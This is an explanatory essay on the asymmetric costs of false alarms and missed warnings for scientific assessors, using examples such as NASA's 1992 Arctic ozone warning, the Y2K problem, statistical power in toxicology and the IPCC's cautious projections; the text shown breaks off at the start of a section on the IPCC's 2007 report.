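# False Alarms and Missed Warnings: The Unequal Costs to Scientists and Assessment Bodies

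## False alarms, missed warnings and who pays for each

Governments, companies and the public depend on specialists to answer questions about hazards that they cannot answer themselves, such as whether a pesticide causes cancer or how far the climate will warm. An assessor judges how large such a risk is and reports it, while an official decides what to do about it. Some assessors work alone, and others sit on an assessment body, an organisation or panel that reports on the state of knowledge about a risk, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming.

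A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even if everyone had ignored the warning. A missed warning is a harm that occurred after those responsible for warning of it did so too weakly, too late or not at all. A common claim is that a false alarm hurts the assessor more than a missed warning does. A false alarm is visible and can be traced to a particular scientist, so it damages that scientist's reputation. The harm from a missed warning may be spread so thinly over so many people that nobody asks who should have spoken. If the claim is right, assessors have a reason to keep quiet even when silence is riskier for everyone else.

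Caviola and colleagues found in *Crying wolf* that people in a position to warn expect to look alarmist, and to be seen as responsible for wasted resources, if the risk does not materialise. They found this for natural, technological and financial risks, in American and Chinese samples, and among local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. This is evidence of what potential warners fear, which may differ from what happens to them afterwards.

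### The two errors and the trade-off between them

Crossing the assessor's choice with the state of the world gives four outcomes.

| | Harm would come if nobody acted | No harm would come |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Assessor stays silent** | Missed warning | Correct silence |

The columns describe what would have happened without any response, which matters when people heed a warning. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail, the owner drains the reservoir, and the dam stands. If the dam would have failed otherwise, the case belongs in the top left cell, even though an onlooker sees only a warning and no disaster. The table is also a simplification, because a weak or late warning has to be counted as silence.

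With a fixed body of evidence, an assessor can make false alarms rarer only by making missed warnings more common, and vice versa. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 pesticides, of which 100 cause cancer. For each one, it starts from the null hypothesis that the pesticide has no effect, and it declares the pesticide harmful if the results would be improbable enough under that hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, or false alarm, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error, or missed warning. If the laboratory accepts a type I error rate of 5% and its experiments are large enough to catch 80% of the harmful pesticides, it will declare 45 of the 900 harmless pesticides harmful and miss 20 of the 100 harmful ones.

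Manufacturers complain about the 45, so the laboratory tightens its type I error rate to 1% and wrongly condemns only 9 pesticides. But harmful pesticides must now also produce stronger results to be detected, and with experiments of the same size the laboratory misses about 44 of them (the figures assume a standard one-sided test). If it then doubles the number of animals in each experiment and keeps the 1% standard, it still condemns 9 harmless pesticides but misses only about 12 harmful ones. Both errors are now lower than in the first round because the laboratory has more evidence. The legal scholar Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, describes the trade-off as inherent in this kind of testing, since no general method minimises both error rates at once.

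In the example, the type I error resembles a false alarm only because the laboratory started by assuming no harm. *You're Just Not My Type (of error)*, a blog post on regulation, explains the terms with a criminal trial, where the type I error is convicting an innocent person. If the court presumed guilt, the type I error would be acquitting a guilty person. Similarly, if a laboratory presumed each pesticide harmful and asked for evidence to the contrary, its type I error would be clearing a dangerous pesticide. Adelman recommends roughly this approach for environmental standards, under the name of equivalence testing.

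Careful writers confuse the labels too. Adelman uses "type I" for the error of believing a dangerous thing safe and, a few lines later, for the risk of overregulating. He also defines the power of a test as the probability of a type II error, when it is one minus that probability. "False alarm" and "missed warning" avoid this confusion because they keep their meaning whichever hypothesis a scientist tests.

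### A finding, a warning and a regulation

People arguing about false alarms often conflate three mistakes: a scientist publishes a false finding, an assessor warns the public of a harm that was never going to happen, or a government restricts something safe. Each can happen without the others, and evidence about how often one happens is of little use in estimating how often the others do.

Scientists and assessors use different standards of proof because their errors have different consequences. Scientists accept a finding of toxicity only when the chance of a false positive is slight. *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), a review of Carl Cranor's book of that name, explains that later research builds on accepted results, so a false one can damage work far from the original study. That is a good reason for a journal to be strict, but much less clearly a reason for an assessor to say nothing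 to people who are drinking the water. If an assessor tells them that a contaminant has perhaps one chance in twenty of causing cancer, and it later proves harmless, the warning was a false alarm in the sense of the table, but the estimate may still have been scientifically sound.

Warning is also separate from regulation. A forecaster who issues a needless storm warning has regulated nothing. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects examples of the opposite error, including lead in petrol, Minamata disease and environmental tobacco smoke. It calls them false negatives, defined as cases where early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. In cases that fit this definition, the failure lay with those who could have acted, so these are not missed warnings in the sense of the table. The agency's well-known comparison of false positives with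 false negatives (the subject of a later section) therefore concerns regulators' errors more than assessors'.

### How probable a harm must be before the public should want a warning

Because of this trade-off, someone must choose how much evidence to require, and the losses from the two errors should determine that choice. Let F be the total public loss from a false alarm, including needless evacuation, the withdrawal of useful products and worry. Let M be the total public loss from a missed warning. Assume that both correct outcomes involve no loss, and let p be the probability that the harm will occur if nobody acts.

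If the assessor warns, the public loses F in the event that no harm was coming, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the assessor stays silent, the public loses M in the event that the harm arrives, so the expected cost is pM. Warning is the cheaper course when

(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the public's warning threshold, the probability of harm above which the assessor should issue a warning. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 50% if the two errors cost the same, and 10% if a missed warning costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

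If F is 10 units and M is 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. Suppose an assessor warns of 10,000 separate hazards, each with a 1% probability. About 100 of the warnings will be correct and about 9,900 will be false alarms. The public would lose about 9,900 × 10 = 99,000 units from the false alarms, and about 100 × 990 = 99,000 units if the assessor stayed silent about all the hazards. The two policies are therefore equally good at the threshold, and warning is better for any hazard more probable than 1%. If each hazard had a 5% probability, about 95 in 100 warnings would still be false, but the public would lose about five times as much from silence as from warning.

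A high share of false alarms can therefore be correct policy, and doesn't by itself show that an assessor warns too readily. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), an average of 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. By the arithmetic above, warnings with that record do more good than harm on average if an unannounced tornado does more than three times as much harm as a needless warning. A critic who thinks the share is too high has to dispute that ratio or show that forecasters could get better evidence.

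Acting on a correct warning costs money and prevents only some of the harm, but the formula treats the warning as free and fully effective. M is better read as the net loss that a timely warning would have prevented. If a warning can avert only half of the harm in the example, M drops from 990 to 495 and the threshold rises to about 2%. The formula also treats each false alarm as a separate event. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the resulting loss belongs in F, which raises the threshold further. The size of this effect has to be estimated from observation.

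A statistical significance level is also different from p. In the laboratory's first round, 45 of the 125 pesticides it declared harmful (36%) were harmless, even though its type I error rate was only 5%. That rate is the share of harmless pesticides that the test declares harmful. The probability that a particular pesticide is harmful also depends on how common harmful ones are and how well the test detects them. Adelman notes that an American appeals court confused the two in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), when it took a 95% confidence level to mean that a scientific fact was at least 95% certain.

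### Talbot Page's argument about toxic chemicals

The environmental economist Talbot Page gave an early statement of the asymmetry in a 1978 article on toxic chemicals and similar risks. In the passage Adelman quotes, Page considers a substance with modest benefits and a possible catastrophic effect. Page concludes that wrongly believing it harmless is a much worse mistake than wrongly believing it dangerous, because the first brings on a catastrophe that outweighs the benefits, while the second only loses the benefits.

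The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* reports that Page wanted regulators to balance the social costs of both errors, which he judged better than any approach aimed solely at avoiding one of them. This requires the cost and probability of each error. The threshold formula is the simplest version of this rule. For a single yes-or-no hazard, it needs only one probability because the two add up to one. Page knew that the probabilities are hard to obtain. Where the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, he proposed a rule of thumb: treat a substance as hazardous if there is "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety, without waiting until harm is more likely than not. Under the formula, "more likely than not" is the right standard only when the two errors have equal costs.

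*A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Page, 1981) proposes using the same approach to interpret a statute. Page wrote the paper while in residence at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to work out what the act meant by "unreasonable risk". He based his definition on minimising expected cost, and added that a complete definition would also have to consider equity, meaning who bears the costs.

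The argument for caution applies better to some hazards than others. It works well for food colourings, which people can easily give up, and for products with safer substitutes. The National Academies list three conditions for caution to be protective in general: a missed hazard must do far more harm than a false alarm, regulating must not draw scarce resources away from other needs, and removing the suspect substance must not create serious new risks. The second and third conditions fail often enough to matter. For example, if a regulator with a small staff spends a year on a harmless chemical, it has less time to examine harmful ones.

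The National Academies also object that Page sorts substances into carcinogens and non-carcinogens, when the practical question is usually how potent a substance is and how much exposure to allow. If limits can vary continuously, a small error in the estimate makes the limit slightly too strict or too loose, and the change in control costs largely offsets the change in harm. The costs of the two errors then differ less. The Academies acknowledge that this may not hold for risks such as biotechnology or climate change, where an error might not stay small.

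### Public cost and assessor's cost

F and M are both costs to the public. The claim at the start of this section is about the costs to the person or body that made the error, such as lost reputation, lost funding or a lost job. The size of the public costs doesn't determine the size of these personal ones. A needless evacuation may lose a town a day's wages and end the forecaster's career. A pollutant that nobody flagged may shorten thousands of lives, while the toxicologist who had doubts about it retires with honours. An assessor who considered only the personal costs would use a different warning threshold from one based on the public costs, and a later section calculates how far apart the two can be.

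Page's argument therefore cannot support the common claim, though it is easy to cite as if it did. It gives a reason for society to tolerate many false alarms from its assessors, but whether assessors suffer for them is a separate question of fact, on which the testimony conflicts. The National Academies report that many risk analysts regard a false assurance of safety as far worse than a false alarm, and that an analyst's own sense of responsibility encourages high estimates of risk. *Crying wolf* would lead readers to expect the opposite.

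The two may be describing different jobs. The analysts follow agency conventions. The EPA's cancer assessors, for instance, routinely take their figures from the most sensitive species and strain of test animal. An analyst who overestimates a risk while following such a convention has done what the office always does. Caviola and colleagues found that reluctance to warn was strongest when people would hold the warner responsible for the judgement itself, such as when there is only one warner, or when the risk is speculative and objective evidence is lacking. They suggest a system that lets experts warn anonymously. This would protect the warner's reputation without changing the public's stake in the warning.

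## Why a false alarm is noticed and a missed warning often is not

Before an error can hurt an assessor's reputation, somebody has to notice it and trace it to the assessor. This is often easy with a false alarm. Suppose a volcanologist announces on 1 March that a volcano will probably erupt within a month. The forecast has a named author, and on 1 April anyone can see whether the volcano has erupted. If it hasn't, hotel owners who closed for the month can show from their accounts what they lost, and a mayor who opposed evacuating the area has a reason to keep bringing up the false alarm.

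Suppose a factory uses a solvent for decades, and the solvent raises the number of cancers in a city from 1,000 to 1,050. Several dozen chemists saw worrying results, but none warned anyone. Critics have no statement to quote and no obvious reason to blame one chemist over the others. The tumours appear twenty years later, when many of the chemists have retired. No patient can show that theirs is one of the extra 50 cases, so none can show that a warning would have saved them. The manufacturer may be the only one that still has the data, and it does not want to publicise them.

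These two examples differ in the hazard as well as in the error. If the volcano erupts without a warning, the error is easy to notice because the eruption has a date and known victims, and survivors can blame the observatory (a later section covers missed warnings that brought punishment). If a chemist wrongly warns that the solvent will cause 50 extra cancers over thirty years, the false alarm may be as hard to detect as the missed warning would have been. The common claim that false alarms are noticed and missed warnings often are not therefore fits best where assessors raise false alarms about sudden events and miss slow ones. Whatever the hazard, an assessor who publishes an estimate that proves too low leaves a statement that critics can quote, while one who stays silent does not.

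Even in well-known cases, it is hard to establish why a warning was not given. In May 1985 British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole, a severe seasonal thinning of the layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, and the usual explanation for why NASA had not reported the hole is that its software discarded the low readings as errors. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a post on a blog by climate scientists, Gavin (2017) admits having often repeated this explanation before looking for a reference and finding that it was not accurate. By contrast, NASA's mistaken prediction of 1992 is easy to look up because it was made at a news conference.

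### Experiments on blame

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than a failure to act that does the same harm. It applies here because issuing a false alarm is an action, while missing a warning is usually an omission. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a well-known 1991 experiment, this time with 313 American participants. In one story, John, a tennis player, dines with his opponent the night before a final. He knows that the opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. Some participants read that John recommended the dressing, and others read that the opponent ordered it unprompted and John said nothing. The opponent falls ill in both versions.

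Participants judged the harmful action to be more immoral than the harmful omission by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, depending on the comparison, and judged the person more responsible for it by 0.40 to 0.53. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 means about two-thirds of the people who read about an action judged it more harshly than the average person who read about an omission. But participants expected slightly more regret after inaction than after action.

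John's omission is a failure to warn, so the story is unusually relevant, but John wants his opponent to fall ill, while an assessor who stays silent usually hopes that no harm will come. The experiment also holds the harm constant, whereas a missed warning may do far more damage than a false alarm, and that difference could easily outweigh a moderate bias.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, found an effect of similar size, averaging 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Some tests suggested that positive results were more likely to be published, but the effect survived most corrections for this. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an early poster of the analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman suggested that the bias may weaken when a person has a lot of responsibility for whoever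 gets hurt. The published version found signs of this only after adjusting for its small number of studies. If the pattern is real, experiments about tennis players overstate how much silence protects an assessment body, whose job is to warn people.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the result was partly luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found it in five studies of undergraduates. The first study had only 20 participants, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. Participants rated the decision to operate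 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded, even though the facts known at the time of the decision were the same. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, although with a wide margin of error.

Outcome bias counts against both an assessor who raises a false alarm and one whose silence ends in disaster, but it favours silence when the harm is improbable. Warning was the better policy for the previous section's hazards with a 5% probability. Yet an assessor who warns of 100 such hazards will look wrong about 95 times, while one who says nothing will look wrong about 5 times. Even if both kinds of error are equally visible, an observer who judges by results will prefer the silent assessor unless each disaster counts for at least 19 times as much as each false alarm.

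Another proposed explanation is that people care less about victims whom they know only as a statistic. The evidence for this has weakened. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more when the victim had already been chosen, even when they learned nothing else about that person. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) then reported that teaching donors that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones made them give less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. But Maier and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 2007 study's identified-victim effect and estimated it at zero, according to the study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Their confidence interval ruled out an effect that explained more than 0.3% of the variation in responses. Majumder, Tai and colleagues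 (2024) repeated a different experiment with 2,003 Americans and also found no support for the effect.

These studies are mostly about willingness to help, which is not the same as willingness to blame an assessor. The solvent example can also be explained without the effect. Its patients go unnoticed because none of them can prove that the lack of a warning harmed them, however much sympathy the public has for people with cancer.

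### NASA's Arctic warning of 1992

In the winter of 1991–92, about 100 scientists joined a NASA-led expedition to measure the Arctic stratosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, carry chlorine up to the stratosphere, where it mostly stays locked in compounds that do not attack ozone. But below about −78°C, clouds form whose particles free the chlorine. In sunlight, the freed chlorine destroys ozone in a repeating cycle that involves chlorine monoxide. The total loss depends on how much chlorine monoxide builds up and how long the cold lasts.

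On 20 January 1992 a research aircraft flew into the polar vortex, the mass of cold air that circles the Arctic in winter. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992), chlorine monoxide reached a record 1,500 parts per trillion that month, compared with a normal level of about 20 at middle latitudes in summer. Over substantial areas, chlorine monoxide was abundant enough to destroy at least 1% of the ozone each day.

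The expedition's leaders then had to choose which of the two errors to risk. NASA (2023) recounts in its history of the ozone programme that they considered waiting two months, until the expedition ended. Some researchers thought the evidence too uncertain to publish. But if the leaders waited and the fears were correct, a hole would open over people who had not been warned. In 1989, participants in earlier ozone research had agreed to keep anything still in dispute among them out of press releases and congressional testimony, but NASA did not apply that rule in 1992.

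On 3 February Michael Kurylo, the project manager, and James Anderson, the chief scientist, told a news conference in Washington that an ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere was increasingly likely. They said 30% of the ozone could disappear by March. "Everyone should be alarmed about this," Kurylo said. The Senate voted 96–0 to speed up the phase-out of CFCs, and on 11 February President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995.

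The hole never formed. The stratosphere had begun to warm in the second half of January, before the news conference. Temperatures were low enough for the clouds to form, on and off, over only 39 days, compared with 68 in an average winter. Satellite readings of chlorine monoxide inside the vortex fell from 2 parts per billion in January to below 1 in February. The American Institute of Physics reported that about 20% of the ozone disappeared at altitudes of 16 to 17 kilometres, but that was well short of a hole. The team announced on 30 April that its fears had not come true.

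The warning had two named authors, a date and a season in which satellites could check it. It also had critics with motives for attacking it. The *Washington Times* printed a column headed "NASA Cries Wolf on Ozone" that singled out Kurylo, and the *Wall Street Journal* described another blow to NASA's credibility. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, suggested that NASA had timed the announcement to support its budget request, and quoted an unnamed NASA scientist who said the agency "really jumped the gun".

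Some of the critics were scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NASA's partner in ozone research. Melvyn Shapiro, a NOAA meteorologist, called the work "Chicken Little research" and said the issue was about money. He later apologised after colleagues working with NASA objected. David Hofmann, also of NOAA, complained that NASA had not mentioned the volcano Pinatubo, whose eruption in 1991 might have made the year exceptional. The expedition's data supported NASA on this point, since they gave no evidence that the eruption had much effect on Arctic chemistry. NASA was also blamed for Senator Al Gore's remark about an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, the site of Bush's summer home, because many people thought the agency had made it.

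In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues use the episode to illustrate what they call erring on the side of least drama. They write that they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for being too undramatic. The four scholars did not count cases systematically, but their observation fits the idea that false alarms attract more motivated critics.

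Brysse and colleagues also argue that the attacks made NASA more cautious. They quote an unnamed spokesman who said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". According to NASA's history, he was explaining why NASA would not issue an interim report with the latest, more reassuring findings, as some members of the team wanted. He also defended the original announcement, citing the high chlorine monoxide readings. On this account, waiting for a complete story delayed a correction, so the remark is poor evidence that the agency had resolved to withhold future warnings. A year later, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was still publicising worrying data, though in careful terms. Its *ozone destroying chlorine exist longer this year than last* (1993) reports that chlorine monoxide had stayed abundant into early March, and quotes the lead scientist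 as seeing no obvious Arctic ozone hole.

A highly visible error can bring public ridicule without ending a career. Kurylo seems to have suffered less personally than the headlines would suggest. He was still managing NASA's upper atmosphere research in 1997, according to the agency's history, which also quotes him on the ozone hole in 2000.

The February warning was a false alarm about the spring of 1992, but the scientists' more general warning has proved more accurate. In April they said that a larger loss was very likely in some future, colder winter. Brysse and colleagues, citing NASA, report that after prolonged cold in the winter of 2010–11 Arctic ozone fell to its lowest recorded level, leaving a hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years. This supports the chemistry behind the warning but does not make the forecast for 1992 correct.

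### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

The 1992 case is easy to classify because nothing anyone did in February could have changed the ozone layer by March. Most warnings are meant to change the outcome, and one that succeeds can look like a false alarm (the preparedness paradox), as with the drained reservoir in the previous section.

How much an uneventful result reveals depends on how effective the response was. Let h be the probability, judged beforehand, that the harm would occur if nobody acted, and let e be the probability that the response would prevent it. By Bayes' rule, once the harm has failed to appear, the probability that the danger was real is

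he / (he + 1 − h).

Suppose h, the initial probability that the danger was real, is 50%. If the response had a 90% chance of working, a quiet outcome lowers that probability only to 47%, which is almost no evidence of a false alarm. If the response had a 10% chance of working, the probability falls to 9%, and if it could not have worked at all, as with the Arctic ozone hole feared in 1992, the probability falls to zero. Anyone who treats a quiet outcome as proof of a false alarm is therefore assuming that the precautions could not have worked.

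The Year 2000 problem shows how hard it can be to estimate e. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. People warned of problems ranging from billing errors to the collapse of power grids. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. When the date came, the failures were scattered. The American military temporarily lost the ability to process data from some reconnaissance satellites. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But electricity, banking and air travel carried on, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

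Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy and Russia, prepared late and spent comparatively little, yet had few serious failures. In the formula, e was lower for those countries, so their quiet New Year is stronger evidence that the danger was small. It counts heavily against the most alarming forecasts, because if ordinary unrepaired equipment had been likely to bring down power grids, some grids should have failed where people had repaired the least. It also suggests that richer countries could have saved money by leaving minor systems alone and fixing any that broke.

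The experience of countries that spent little does not show that a large American bank could safely have done nothing. Those countries tended to depend less on computers. They could install software that foreign suppliers had already corrected, and by starting late they could learn from others which systems needed attention. Their precautions were therefore more effective than their budgets suggest. The early counts may also have missed some failures, as the Sheffield hospital took months to discover its mistake.

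### Telling a prevented harm from an imaginary one

A direct test of an unprotected system is better evidence than a comparison between countries. Before 2000, an engineer could set an unrepaired computer's clock forward to 2000 to see what it did. If a payroll program then treated every employee as not yet born, the fault was real, whatever happened later on New Year's Day. If a lift or a pump kept running, that part of the warning was mistaken. Such tests do not show how separate failures would have combined, or how quickly staff would have fixed them.

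CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country can serve as a comparison to test what limiting them did for the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out most of it. To estimate what this prevented, scientists simulate a world without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 the modelled atmosphere had lost about two-thirds of its 1980 ozone. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and his colleagues calculated that, without the treaty, the cold Arctic winter of 2010–11 would have produced a far deeper ozone hole than the one scientists observed.

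Both results depend on how much CFC the modellers assume industry would have produced without the treaty. The United States had banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and other governments might have imposed controls of their own once the damage became obvious. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the danger of unchecked CFCs than of how much harm the treaty prevented.

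A sceptic who also distrusts the models can check the steps between the precaution and the harm, many of which scientists can measure. By the end of 1994, according to NASA's history, three years of satellite data had ruled out sea spray and volcanic gases as the main source of the chlorine over Antarctica. In 1995 NASA reported the first measured fall in one of the ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2003 researchers found that ozone loss in the upper stratosphere had slowed since 1997, although not every scientist accepted the result. If the chemicals had declined but ozone loss had not slowed, that would have been evidence that the warnings were wrong about the cause.

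Such checks are most convincing when someone has predicted what would happen if people acted. In 1992 the magazine Reason, which considered the ozone scare overblown, reported that atmospheric chlorine was expected to peak around the turn of the century under the controls already agreed. In September 2000 Kurylo said that the ozone-destroying gases in the stratosphere were only then reaching their peak.

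## Why scientific standards of proof tolerate missed hazards

An assessor may stay silent about a real hazard not only from fear of blame but also because the usual statistical test failed to detect it. A 5% significance level limits false findings, but how often researchers miss a real hazard depends on the size of the effect and the number of animals or people they study.

Suppose a laboratory feeds a chemical to 50 rats and keeps another 50 as controls, and that untreated rats never get the cancer being studied. On a standard one-sided test, at least five of the dosed rats must develop the cancer for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the chemical gives cancer to one rat in 20, the researchers should expect only two or three cases, and there is about a 90% chance that they will find fewer than five and miss the hazard.

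If the chemical gives cancer to one rat in 100, a study of this size will almost never detect it, though the same risk in a million people would mean 10,000 cases. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 670 rats in each group. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study with 50 rats at each of three doses and 50 controls. At the same cost per rat, the larger study would cost about $20 million.

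In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, the environmental health researcher Philippe Grandjean writes that scientists conventionally accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect, four times the accepted chance of a false positive. He also complains that people read a non-significant result as evidence of safety. If none of 50 dosed rats developed cancer, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Grandjean recommends that researchers report this upper limit so that readers can see how large a hazard the study might have missed.

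Researchers cannot always enlarge the sample. Grandjean cites a 2007 estimate that monitoring at the time would miss 55% of precipitous declines in polar bears and between 72% and 90% of those in various whales. The polar bear figure is the chance of missing a steep decline, so Grandjean is wrong to infer from it that more than half of the world's polar bears would have to disappear before a decline became statistically significant. Still, the estimate shows that biologists who wait for statistical significance will often wait too long.

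A study's failure to detect an effect leads to a missed warning only if the assessor requires statistical significance before issuing a warning. Philosophers of science have long asked whether assessors should relax that standard when the stakes are high.

### Should scientists weigh the consequences of error?

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot manage this risk without making ethical judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free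 of defects.

Douglas extended the argument to decisions that scientists make before they accept or reject a hypothesis. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have counted the tumours on the slides of the rats' livers three times, with different results. For the third count, in 1990, the paper industry had a contractor assemble seven pathologists, who could not agree and decided by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous, and an official who sees only the totals cannot correct for either habit. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because they could have recognised the higher doses from visible damage to the liver.

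The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The threshold formula in the first section shows why this is appealing. Suppose there is a 5% probability that a solvent causes cancer. A hospital with a good substitute may stop using the solvent, while a factory without one may reasonably carry on. A scientist who calls the solvent "safe" or "dangerous" has chosen one threshold for both.

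Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can just report probabilities. He wrote that to report a probability of 5% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which could also be mistaken. He was right that some judgement remains, but it may matter much less than in a decision to accept or reject a hypothesis outright. Few officials would act differently if the correct figure were 6%. His objection has more force when the experts cannot tell whether the figure is 1% or 30%.

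Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, answers that scientists in that position should not give a single figure. They can give a range, state what follows from each set of assumptions, or say that they do not know. They can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. Betz's model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends how to express each in words or numbers. The levels run from a quantity that scientists can barely measure to one with a full probability distribution. Betz takes this position because he wants elected officials, not a handful of experts, to decide how much risk the public should bear.

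Betz thinks that a sufficiently hedged statement leaves no doubt worth worrying about. Douglas had already objected, in a 2009 book, that deciding whether an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough is itself a moral judgement. The philosopher Stephen John, in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, replies that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise argues that the form in which advisers must communicate forces them to make such judgements. For example, the IPCC reserves "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, so an author who thinks the probability is around two in three must choose between "likely" and the weaker "more likely than not". Either could mislead an official, and the choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

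Hedging can also contribute to missed warnings, because a statement weak enough to be certain may be too weak to make anyone act. "We cannot rule out a collapse," for example, is true of many ice sheets, banks and bridges. Grandjean thinks that lay readers take a string of caveats to mean that the research proves nothing. Betz's approach keeps assessors from saying anything false, but it does not ensure that officials hear about the danger in time. He accepts that heavily qualified advice might lead to worse decisions, but says that critics have not provided detailed evidence that it does.

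### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists are slower to raise their estimate of a risk than to lower it. An even-handed standard of proof, however strict, would make them equally slow to do either. They first cite earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than in any model the IPCC assessed for its 2007 report.

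Their second source is a series of open-ended interviews from 2008 to 2011. Brysse interviewed ozone scientists and assessment authors, and O'Reilly interviewed researchers who study the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been more severe than those in the IPCC's report. He attributed this to the "crying wolf principle", that people stop believing anyone who cries wolf too often. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said that every report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made later authors more careful.

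In 2007 the climate modeller James Hansen described "scientific reticence", a pressure on scientists to write cautious papers full of caveats. He attributed it to a wish to avoid saying anything that might prove slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues object that such a wish would produce errors in both directions. They prefer Hansen's later suggestion that scientists' fear of crying wolf is more immediate than their fear of "fiddling while Rome ...".

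Brysse and colleagues think political attacks only partly explain this fear. The attacks were concentrated in the United States, while IPCC authors come from all over the world. The low projections also predate the theft of climate scientists' emails from a British university in 2009. The four scholars therefore look for another cause in the norms of science. Scientists expect one another to be calm and restrained, so a colleague who announces a dramatic result may seem to have lost objectivity. If this is right, protecting scientists from politicians and newspapers would remove only some of the bias, because they would still worry about their colleagues' opinions.

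To show that the norm operates even without political pressure, Brysse and colleagues describe the debate in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet many geologists resisted the idea. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues tended to favour whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". But this is a dramatic idea that won wide acceptance, and showing that scientists are too sceptical of such ideas would also require counting the ones they rightly rejected.

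The evidence from climate projections has similar limits. The comparisons are few and use much of the same data. Stefan Rahmstorf, who led the comparison that found the shortfall in the 2001 sea-level projection, also co-wrote a 2009 review that Brysse and colleagues treat as independent confirmation. A low projection may also have a purely technical cause, such as a process the models left out. And the IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated the subsequent rise in both temperature and sea level.

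### Two errors in the IPCC's 2007 report

The IPCC's 2007 report overstated one hazard and understated another. The overstatement was in its volume on the impacts of climate change, which said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciologists knew that such large glaciers could not melt so quickly. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

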